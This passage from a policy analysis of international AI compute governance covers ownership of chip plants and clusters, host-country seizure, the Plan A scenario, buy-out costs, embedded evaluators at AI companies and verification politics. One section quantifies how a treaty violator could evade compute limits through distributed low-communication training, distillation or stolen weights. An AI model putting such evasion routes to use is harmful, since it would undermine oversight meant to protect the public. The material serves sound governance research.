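### Owning the chip plants

None of these proposals would put the existing chip plants under international ownership. Hausenloy and colleagues rely on export controls and monitoring, and MacAskill would have governments promise to buy large numbers of chips.

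The closest proposal dates from 2024, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking a reported $5–7 trillion for new chip plants and data centres. Guerreschi's *Building a democratic global governance of AI through a public-private consortium* suggested turning the venture into a consortium open to all states and companies on equal terms. The consortium would have added new plants without taking over TSMC's.

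A body that wanted to own existing plants would do best to start with TSMC's packaging lines for AI chips. It would have to buy the lines or persuade Taiwan to force a sale, keep TSMC's engineers working there, and get every member to outlaw rival lines, including China's. Owning the plants that make logic dies would be a much bigger commitment, because the body would also run much of the chip supply for phones and laptops.

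Inspection and licensing together would provide most of the control that international ownership of chip plants would, without a forced sale. Resident inspectors can count packaged chips as they leave the plant, and a licensor can decide who receives them. An international owner would have better records and could refuse an order without explaining itself to the manufacturer. The case for ownership is stronger for data centres, because it is very hard for outsiders to find out what the chips inside them compute.

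### Four premises about owning compute

The argument for owning the largest clusters has four premises:

- An operator knows what its own machines are computing.
- An operator attracts staff who understand the technology.
- Countries and companies that share one project stop racing each other.
- Any large cluster outside the project is suspect.

An operator knows its workloads if its own staff schedule the jobs. An owner that ran only its own models would also know which weights each chip should hold, so it could notice unfamiliar weights more easily than a commercial cloud company, which hosts thousands of customers' models and expects them to change. MacAskill's project would lose some of this advantage by hiring contractors, unless the member states had their own people among the operators.

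The premise about staff is less secure. Hausenloy and colleagues expect exclusive access to the largest machines to attract the world's best researchers. But they would also subject those researchers to lifestyle monitoring, secrecy agreements backed by prison sentences, and a ban on similar work after they left, and many good people would refuse these terms. Each researcher would also see only part of the work, so that no single thief could take everything. Few employees would then see enough to recognise a disguised training run.

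A monopoly would end the commercial race among the members' own companies, since none could lawfully train a better frontier model. Governments would still have reasons to compete, and each could copy what it learned, as Pakistan did after Khan's time at Urenco's Dutch partner. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. If MAGIC's researchers found a way to match an existing model with a much smaller one, anyone who applied the method to a larger model might get a far more capable one. They therefore propose vetting research before sharing it, even with members. But a government that cannot see the research cannot tell whether its partners are gaining more from the project than it is. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, by contrast, called for countries to be "thoroughly informed at all times" about what the authority was doing.

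Joint ownership does not guarantee a slower pace. MacAskill would have the project fund training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to put it far enough ahead that it could slow down at critical moments. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. If China stayed outside the project, it might respond by speeding up.

The main claim of the 1946 argument was that any facility outside international ownership is suspect, and most of the AI proposals do not apply this claim to computing clusters. MAGIC would ban large training runs but not the possession of chips, so inspectors who found a private cluster would still have to show what it was computing. Under MacAskill's plan, a cluster in a country outside the project would break no rule. The IOCCR comes closest to a rule against possession, because once its own sites held most frontier chips, a large cluster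 anywhere else would need an explanation.

Even then, somebody would have to find the cluster, and owning other sites would not help with that.

Member states would also have to check the international owner. The consultants of 1946 wanted a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, to oversee the authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. A committee could audit the owner's budget but could not verify its computations, so member states would want independent logs, recomputation and sealed devices at the owner's sites. Ownership was meant to make these tools unnecessary, but they would be easier to use on one operator that had agreed to cooperate than on dozens of companies.

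### Seizure by the host country

The most serious objection to international ownership is that it would not prevent a host country from seizing a site by force. A host that seized a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. If the owner had left the weights of a frontier model there, the host might not need to train its own.

The consultants of 1946 did not think the authority could defend its plants against the host country, and they expected any UN guard to be "little more than a token". They instead proposed spreading the plants among the major powers, so that a country that seized the plants on its soil would gain nothing the others lacked. Strategic balance would take priority over need for electricity in deciding which countries got plants, and each host could choose the location within its borders. The authority would also keep its stocks of dangerous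 material small. The consultants estimated that a country would need at least a year after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war, which would give the others time to prepare.

That protection is much weaker for data centres. The delay falls from a year to weeks, because a seized cluster already works. The owner cannot keep the dangerous stock small either, because the chips that serve customers could also train a forbidden model.

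Spreading the sites evenly would also take a long time. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that it will have a little less than 70% in 2031, with China at about 15% and Europe at 5%. Roughly 15 million of today's 20 million H100-equivalents would be American. If that compute stayed in place and every new chip went elsewhere, the world's stock would have to triple to 60 million H100-equivalents before the American share fell to a quarter.

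A perfect balance would still address only part of the danger. In 1946 the threat was that one country would have atomic bombs and the others would not, so equal plants were a sensible answer. If the danger is that nobody can control the AI a country trains, equally large clusters in neighbouring countries help little. The neighbours might even start their own training runs in response.

Later proposals mostly try to make a seized site useless.

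| Plan | Where the sites would be | What would make seizure unattractive |
|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal, 1946 | Spread among the major powers | Other countries would have similar plants |
| MAGIC | A neutral country such as Singapore, or fewer than ten linked laboratories | Physical security and the host's neutrality |
| MacAskill's project | Half in the United States, the rest in other founding countries | Kill switches, and weights split among the founders |
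| IOCCR | A few remote places | Remote shutdown, built-in destruction or missile strikes |
| Plan A | New data centres in third countries, or at home with kill switches | The rival could destroy or disable them |

A neutral host like Singapore would be less likely than a great power to seize the laboratory, but also less able to stop a great power from seizing it.

MacAskill's siting rule makes the United States the obvious candidate to attempt a seizure, and he says the kill switches, which the leaders of all the founding countries could access, are there to guard against American defection. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. This would protect the stored weights, but a model has to be decrypted to run, and the chips in the American half could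 train a new one. The kill switches would therefore have to work on hardware that American engineers could open, and researchers have no working prototype of an on-chip mechanism that could be trusted to do this.

Chip plants are in one respect safer than data centres to place in a host country, because they depend on spare parts, chemicals and maintenance from several countries, and production would suffer soon after a seizure. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan. A data centre needs little except electricity and cooling, so it could keep running for years while its chips gradually failed.

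### Plan A and its siting rules

The scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* takes a different approach, which the AI Futures Project recommends rather than forecasts. The United States and China would prevent AI from rapidly automating its own improvement, publish how they train frontier models, let other countries and companies catch up, and keep the resulting growth in computing power reversible. The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, sets out these principles in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

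No international body would own the chips. The two governments would tell chipmakers to supply only licensed customers and would move existing chips to licensed data centres, which *Introducing Plan A* calls "whitesites". Existing companies, such as OpenAI and Alibaba, would keep training models below a capability limit that both countries would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, development would pause at roughly the level of the best human experts while researchers worked on making more capable systems safe.

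The siting rules are meant to make growth in computing power reversible if the agreement collapses. Kokotajlo expects the world's computing power to grow tenfold or even a hundredfold while the agreement lasts, so a race that resumed afterwards would be much faster than the one the agreement had stopped. The plan would undo that growth by destroying the data centres built since the deal. The United States might build its new ones in Mongolia, which borders China, and China might build its own in Canada, which borders the United States, so that each side's new chips would be within easy reach of its rival. Destroying a data centre in a third country would carry less risk of a world war than bombing the rival's homeland. Alternatively, each side could build at home and give its rival a kill switch.

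If the 1946 plan had collapsed, every major power would have been left with working nuclear plants on its own soil, whereas Plan A would try to leave both powers without their newer data centres. That suits AI better, because it removes some of the dangerous capacity instead of sharing it out. But it would leave the older data centres intact, and in the scenario the world already has about 200 million H100-equivalents in early 2029. Destroying everything built later would therefore return both powers to the original race.

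Kokotajlo and his colleagues avoid a single owner mainly because they fear a monopoly. He thinks it would be terrible for a few chief executives or one president to control a few huge AI workforces. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the other countries verified what they were doing, and several companies in several countries would reach similar levels of capability. He and his colleagues think anything like the plan has a 5–20% chance of happening, and he gives roughly a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it does.

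Host countries are one weak point of international ownership. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Taiwan and other third parties as peripheral when it depends on them. As a host, Mongolia would have to let one great power build enormous data centres on its land and let another destroy them. It could also change its mind or seize the chips.

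*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique with replies from one of the plan's authors, points out that the scenario has no rule for settling disputes before anyone presses the switch. When a Chinese company makes a worrying discovery, the American and Chinese presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until they agree. The critic compares this unfavourably with nuclear deterrence, because radar can show that missiles are in the air, whereas experts might argue for months about whether a training method is dangerous. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China could also gain by using the switch to provoke the destruction of both countries' data centres.

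The author who replied said that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better one, and still thought the plan was better than no agreement. That seems fair, but a kill switch speeds up the response to a violation only after a government has decided to use it. An international owner would have managers who could stop a job without a confrontation between presidents, and a voting rule for disputed cases. The United States and China would then have to agree on the voting rule, which is the problem Plan A does not address.

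### The price of a buy-out

Buying the world's existing frontier chips and data centres would cost very roughly $600 billion to $2 trillion. The low figure is the price of 20 million H100s at $30,000 each, excluding buildings and power supply. It is somewhat high for the chips alone, since many are no longer new.

The high figure uses a Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimate that a one-year delay would cost a typical 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million, or more than 5% of its total value. This implies that the site is worth around $10 billion. At the rate used earlier, 20 million H100s would need about 20,000 MW, or 200 such sites, which together would be worth $2 trillion.

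Taking over companies would cost more. TSMC's market value passed $1 trillion in 2025 and Nvidia's passed $5 trillion, though a body that wanted only plants would not need Nvidia. A buyer would probably also have to pay more than the market price.

After the initial purchase, the owner would need to spend more every year. Forecasts of AI capital spending over the next five years run as high as $9 trillion, an average of $1.8 trillion a year. For comparison, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the world's military spending at $2.7 trillion in 2024. An agreement that held back frontier AI would reduce the owner's spending, because the owner would not have to keep pace with competitors. In 1946, when far less private property was at stake, the consultants left compensation and initial financing to later negotiations.

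A single laboratory would be far cheaper. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cluster for the leading training run will be worth $20.6 billion in 2028, which a group of rich countries could easily afford. But a laboratory with a monopoly would make part of every other developer's investment worthless, and the companies would demand compensation for that too. MacAskill's estimate is much higher. He expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, about 150 times the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading run in 2028. (Their figure for the run is lower than their figure for the cluster because a run uses up only part of its cluster's value.) Two more years of growth seem unlikely to close the gap between the two estimates.

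Plan A needs much less public money because the companies keep their chips. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that verification would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $10–100 million for a $10 billion site.

### Concentration of power

The 1946 consultants worried that a powerful authority might make "the price of security seem too high", and they wanted to leave as much nuclear work as possible in national and private hands. An international owner of AI computing power could become more powerful than any nuclear authority, because its models might do a large share of the world's research and office work, and it would decide who could use them and for what.

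Supporters of the IOCCR reply that competition would concentrate power anyway, in whichever company or government won, and that an international body could at least have limits written into it. MacAskill thinks an international project would constrain any single country better than an American government project would, but he lists the concentration and abuse of power among the international project's main drawbacks compared with well-regulated companies.

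MacAskill's own voting rules show how hard this is to avoid. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or setting its basic aims, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would together hold only 15% of the equity. They could block a major American proposal but could never pass their own against American opposition. MacAskill defends the American majority as necessary to get the United States to join.

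The IOCCR would start with a strong executive, modelled on the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded in 1951. The High Authority regulated mines and steelworks but did not own them, so it is a precedent more for how to govern such a body than for what the body may own. National governments and a parliament would check the IOCCR's executive from the outset, and the parliament could dismiss it. The organisation could use advanced AI only for a few purposes, such as making safe models and strengthening defences. A large enough minority of member states could order a pause in AI development or shut down computing sites remotely. The proposed threshold for a shutdown is about 30%, though it could be set above 50%.

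The voting threshold for a shutdown is hard to set. With 20 members and one vote each, six countries could switch off machines that the other fourteen had come to depend on, or threaten to do so to extract concessions. A higher threshold would make such blackmail harder, but would also make it easier for a group of countries to protect a dangerous project. If everything else failed, individual states could still bomb the sites, which the proposal puts far from cities for that reason, but only states with suitable missiles could do this.

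Plan A also carries a risk of surveillance, even without a single owner. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan would allow only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to serve customers with a firm guarantee that nobody kept their data. Another 100 million could run with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee and up to 100 billion with none, so about one in a million would be fully private. The author who replied said the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and argued that abuse would be harder than under the alternatives because there would be more AI companies in more countries, under public scrutiny.

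One commenter answered that the governments carrying out such a plan could drop the privacy rules and keep the rest. The limits in an international owner's charter could also be dropped, since the people bound by them would control the machines. A kill switch or a share of the encrypted weights held by another country is harder to remove quietly, but only if that country's engineers can regularly test that it still works.

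## What happens when less computing power is enough

Controlling chips protects against dangerous AI only while building it takes a lot of them. Koopmanschap and Barten name two trends that weaken this protection. Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a treaty has to keep lowering its threshold to cover it. Better chips, and training over slow connections, make any threshold harder to enforce, because the same training can fit into smaller buildings or run on consumer graphics cards. They give no rates for either trend, though the rates determine how long an agreement based on chips would last.

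### How fast the need falls

Researchers measure efficiency by comparing how much compute different generations of models need to reach the same score. One common estimate is that this amount falls about threefold a year, halving roughly every seven and a half months. Another is that it falls about sixfold, halving every four and a half months. Estimates of the decline are higher still for developers reproducing a known result, because they can read what the leader published and train on the leader's outputs. These estimates may be the most relevant to a treaty, since many violators would be trying to reproduce something a lawful developer had already built.

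The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. Some cover only the main training run, while others include cleaner data and further training. A newer, smaller model can also match an older one on a test and still be worse at other tasks.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that progress is speeding up. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. The scores of Anthropic's models on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI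 in its research. The 1.9 figure cannot be converted directly into an efficiency rate, because a point on the index does not correspond to a fixed amount of compute.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, and a violator spreads the run over a year to use as few chips as possible. An H100 working at 40% of peak speed, as in earlier examples, performs about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP a year, so the run needs about 40,000 H100s. If the computing required for the capability falls by a factor of g each year, a run that starts t years from now needs about 40,000 ÷ gᵗ H100s.

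| Start of the run | H100s needed if efficiency triples yearly | H100s needed if it rises sixfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| After 1 year | 13,000 | 6,600 |
| After 2 years | 4,400 | 1,100 |
| After 3 years | 1,500 | 180 |
| After 4 years | 490 | 31 |
| After 5 years | 160 | 5 |

Satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100s that nobody is trying to hide. The run in the table would fit into a site smaller than that after 15 months at the slower rate and nine months at the faster one. After three years it would draw about 1.5 megawatts at the slower rate or 0.2 at the faster one, which is unremarkable for a commercial building. It would fit within the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for undeclared clusters after about seven years at the slower rate, or a little over four at the faster one. If the violator's chips ran at only 20% of peak speed,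 it would need twice as many, which would delay it by less than eight months.

A violator in a hurry would be easier to find because it would need more chips. To finish a training run in a month, it would need about 18,000 H100s after three years at the slower rate, or 2,200 at the faster one. A year-long run would need far fewer chips, but informants would have a year to report it.

Nobody knows whether either rate will continue for three years. A treaty that limited large runs would probably slow efficiency gains, since developers find and test many improvements on large clusters. Some gains may also appear only in large runs, in which case a small, hidden project would benefit less than these averages imply.

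### Ways around a large training run

A violator could divide a run among many small sites. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the sites average their changes and continue from the result. Suppose a violator trains a model with 400 billion weights across 15 sites, each with 100 H100s. At two bytes per weight, each site must send 800 gigabytes of changes every time the sites average. This takes less than two hours over a one-gigabit connection, or about a minute if the site can compress the data a hundredfold. Memory limits how small the sites can be. Training often needs about 16 bytes per weight, so this model would fill 6.4 of the 8 terabytes of chip memory at each site.

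Training an existing model further takes much less compute than building one. If improving a model took 1% of its original compute, a model built with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could be improved in a year on about 400 H100s, even with no gain in efficiency. Reinforcement learning can take considerably more. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for any modification that increases a model's capability, however much compute it uses. That rule would legally cover small runs, but someone would have to test the model before and after the modification to know whether the developer had needed a licence.

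Distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a more advanced model's answers, can take even less computing power. Suppose a developer collects a million answers of 2,000 tokens each from an advanced model. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight in use, and training on it takes about six. If the advanced model uses 100 billion weights per token and the smaller one has 30 billion, generating the answers takes 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP and training on them takes another 3.6 × 10²⁰. The total is less than a tenth of 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty would start to require permission. The developer needs a reasonable small model to start from, but many have been published. The copy usually remains weaker than the original, so distillation mainly spreads capabilities that already exist.

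Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without having to train it. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits in the memory of 32 H100s. Storing each weight in half a byte loses some quality but reduces the number of H100s needed to eight. If the developer has published the weights, nobody has to steal them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the training compute of two models with published weights, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, at about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, above the limit in its draft treaty.

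| Route | Would an inspector notice? | Would a licensor notice? | Would an owner notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training over many sites | At declared sites, by watching the links between them | If cloud companies had to pool their customer records | At its own sites |
| Further training | Often at declared sites, though lawful updates look similar | If the developer applied for a licence or tests revealed new abilities | At its own sites, unless it rented out the chips |
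| Copying outputs | Probably not, because the questions look like ordinary use | If licences required companies to report suspicious customers | If it ran the copied model and examined the questions |
| Stealing weights | Perhaps, from an unusual flow of data out of the site | If the company noticed the theft and reported it | Perhaps, from its own security records |
| Using published weights | No | No | No |

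Inspectors, licensors and owners would all need some outside clue to notice work at a hidden site. But licensors and owners can make several of these routes harder in advance. A licensor could forbid companies to publish the weights of new models, and an owner could keep its own models' weights private. Either could restrict who may query the most capable models. An inspector could at least insist on slow connections. Two terabytes of stolen weights would take 23 days to leave the site at the cap of one megabyte a second described earlier.

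### Chip controls when fewer chips are enough

As the computing power needed falls, tracking chips becomes harder, though not by as much as finding hidden sites. A thief who needs only a few chips can steal them in transit more easily. Eventually a violator might need only chips simple enough to make in a secret plant, though Koopmanschap and Barten think such a plant would remain easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

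Chip controls could still delay the first appearance of a dangerous capability, because developing it first usually takes more compute than reproducing it later. They also limit how many copies of a finished model a violator can run. A group with 180 H100s might train a dangerous model but could not run a million automated researchers. That limit is valuable if the danger is a sudden acceleration of research, but much less valuable if a few answers from the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

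The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It relies on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods, to check compliance. Interviews and whistleblowing do not depend on the number of chips, since an engineer can describe a forbidden project whether it uses 40,000 H100s or 180. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include protection for whistleblowers and four include interviews or human intelligence, but only two would monitor where researchers work.

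AI may also let smaller teams do the same work, which would leave fewer people who could report a secret project. Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it could be far too high. Under the assumptions used earlier, if a secret project needed 30 people instead of 300, the chance that somebody would report it within a year would fall from 78% to 14%.

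Inspecting research is also more intrusive than counting chips. Inspectors might need to read private messages, question scientists about unfinished ideas and track them when they change jobs. Their findings would often be ambiguous, because research into running a lawful model with less computing power could also make it possible to train a forbidden one with less. Inspectors would also have no register of a laboratory's ideas to check their findings against, as they would for chips.

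Tests of finished models are not conclusive either. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, says that results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel adds that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

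Two AI companies have begun to let outsiders inspect their research. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

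Anthropic had started to carry out its pledge by 15 October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) named METR as the first organisation with this access. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

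The other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, another evaluator, belongs to the consulting company Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free use of their models.

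METR's 11-week study, which Anthropic describes as separate from its September pledge, shows both the value and the limits of such access. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much the company's progress had accelerated, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders could hardly have learned this from satellite images or chip records. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other researchers cannot properly check the conclusions.

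Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. An international inspectorate would face a worse version of this problem. To judge how much compute a dangerous model needs, its inspectors would have to learn the methods that reduce that amount, and some might take those methods home to a rival government. Inspecting research could therefore speed up the fall in compute needs that made inspection necessary.

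OpenAI has gone less far. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed.

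The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but argues that they do not fulfil Altman's pledge. None of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, the assessors must tell the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this kind of access exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

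That condition would make informants much less useful to a treaty, because someone reporting a secret run needs to reach inspectors without the employer knowing. OpenAI's employees also have a recent reason for caution. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that the company fired three people in October for what it called breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. A treaty that relied on informants would need someone other than the employer to decide such cases, since almost any useful report about a secret project would also disclose confidential information.

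## What each arrangement asks of states

Inspection, licensing and international ownership would bind only the governments that accepted them, as would an international rule to protect informants. A government that admits inspectors risks exposing its secrets. Under a licensing system, it also gives someone else the power to refuse its requests for licenses, and under international ownership it gives up its plants and computers.

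### Secrets, vetoes and assets

Suppose an American company wants to train a model on 100,000 H100s for 29 days. Under inspection alone, it could start when it liked. If a licensor took 60 days to approve the run, training would finish 89 days after the company applied, and a licensor with Chinese officials on its board might refuse. Under international ownership, the company could only ask the owner to train the model.

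These demands are mostly cumulative. A licensor still needs inspectors, so it sees the same secrets as it would under inspection alone, and it also holds a veto. An owner sees those secrets and takes over plants that earn money and employ voters. This loss is separate from the interference in internal affairs that the Soviet Union complained about in the 1940s.

Inspection is therefore the cheapest of these arrangements for a government to accept. Even so, governments have often refused it.

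### Why access can endanger the inspected state

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have an explanation for why arms control is so rare, which Daley summarised in August 2026 in War on the Rocks, an American magazine on national security. A state needs enough access to its rival's sites to judge whether the rival is complying. But the same access may reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if

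access needed to show compliance ≤ access the inspected state can safely give.

If no level of access satisfies this, two states that would both prefer a limit on weapons still cannot sign one.

How much access inspectors need depends on the technology. Daley also cites a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missiles in silos and biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so inspectors can count them by satellite without entering a base. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, so inspectors have to go inside a plant that may be full of commercial secrets. This is one reason the biological weapons convention has no inspectorate, though Daley notes that disputes over export controls and biodefence also contributed.

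AI clusters are in between. Like silos, they are big, and they use a lot of power, but the same cluster may do permitted research, serve customers and analyse intelligence. Daley tests the argument on a modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors watch them, with no cap on their size. To check a declaration, monitors might want to know how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. From this they could work out how fast the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work.

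Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system must separate information about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state must be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. It would not be enough for inspectors to promise to ignore whatever else they see. Daley says one can only conjecture whether monitoring of frontier computing can meet this requirement against a hostile state.

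Some people are more optimistic. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the blogger amodo proposes that the parties define a narrow set of checkable claims and withhold everything else, including customer data and unrelated infrastructure details.

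Even a perfect proof of a narrow claim reveals something. A rival that saw weekly yes-or-no reports on whether a cluster was training would learn how many runs a company made in a year and how long each took. The parties could hide this by reporting only once a quarter, but a 29-day run could then finish two months before anyone heard of it. Daley adds that rivals can store the reports and analyse them later with better AI, so the inspected state cannot know today how much it is giving away. Progress in AI would help monitors both catch violations and learn things they were not supposed to.

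The argument works only if neither state expects a small lead in AI to become a permanent monopoly, because a state that expects this has no reason to warn its rival about anything. No instrument can ensure that this condition holds. Daley assumes it does and says he has not shown it.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides had other disagreements too, but they never agreed on the number of visits, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

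Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Suppose 20 tremors a year were ambiguous, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors picked sites at random. Three visits would have a 15% chance of finding the test, and seven would have 35%. If four of the 20 were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 51% and 85%.

Scientists can estimate such figures but cannot determine which is high enough, because that depends partly on what a cheating government expects to lose. A 15% chance of exposure deters a government only if it would lose nearly six times as much from exposure as it would gain from an undetected test. At 35%, the loss has to be only about twice the gain. A government that expects its rival to ignore an accusation will want more visits, while one that fears spies will want fewer. Governments must also consider what happens without a full ban. Both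 superpowers lawfully tested underground for decades, which is arguably worse than a ban with only three visits.

An AI agreement would need a similar political choice about how many chips may go unchecked. Of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, the United States has about 15 million and China about 3 million. If inspectors confirmed the use of 98% of the chips in each country, 300,000 American chips and 60,000 Chinese ones would remain in doubt. The American chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in ten days, and the Chinese chips in 48 days. China might therefore demand that the same number of chips remain in doubt in each country, and call that equal treatment. But to leave only 60,000 American chips in doubt, inspectors would have to confirm 99.6% of them, which means more intrusion into American companies. The United States could therefore argue that equal treatment means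 confirming the same percentage in each country.

### Who gains and who loses

The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea hold the chokepoints in the supply of computing power, so what a state would give up depends heavily on who controls the arrangement.

| | Inspection | Licensing by the supplier countries | International ownership of chip plants and large clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
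| United States | Foreigners inspect about 75% of the world's AI compute | Keeps its discretion, loses some sales | Gives up its largest clusters and probably its lead |
| China | Foreigners inspect its data centres and chip plants | Rivals decide what it may buy | Gives up its own chip industry, gains a say over the supply |
| Taiwan | Monitors enter TSMC's plants | Loses some sales | Gives up its most important industry |
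| Netherlands | Monitors follow ASML's machines | Loses up to a fifth of ASML's revenue | Gives up ASML's independence if the body also owns machine production |
| Japan and South Korea | Monitors enter plants for memory and machinery | Lose some sales | Give up plants that also serve ordinary electronics |

Joint ownership would be especially hard on Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. They have hardly any frontier computing power, so their training runs worry no one, yet they would hand over some of their most valuable companies. In return they would get protection from dangerous AI, but so would every other country. They would probably demand money, guaranteed access to the owner's models and a real vote. Taiwan would have another reason to refuse, since other countries care what happens to the island partly because they depend on TSMC.

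If the supplier countries do the licensing, China bears most of the restriction and has no say in it. If China were instead a partner in an international body that owned the sources of computing power, it would help decide where the most advanced chips go, which it cannot do now. But it would have to close or hand over its own chip plants, which it spent years building up to avoid depending on foreign suppliers.

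Beijing may not feel much pressure to accept either arrangement. The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* describes an essay by Da Wei, who directs a security research centre at Tsinghua. In his view, China now sees itself as an equal and worries less that American containment will hold it back. The Next Web infers that China therefore has less reason to trade its leverage, for example over rare earths, for a monitoring agreement it never asked for.

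Countries without frontier companies could gain influence as inspectors. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues that a verifier with frontier laboratories at home might go easy on them, or use inspections to steal rivals' methods. It recommends Australia, which has no such laboratories and hosts 21 stations that monitor for nuclear tests, but concedes that Beijing would not see an American ally as neutral. It also cites Australia's role in 1996, when a single state could block the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in negotiations and Australia rescued it by taking the text to the UN General Assembly. But the treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. A smaller country could provide inspectors and procedures for verifying AI limits, but the arrangement would still need American and Chinese consent.

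### Official positions in Washington and Beijing

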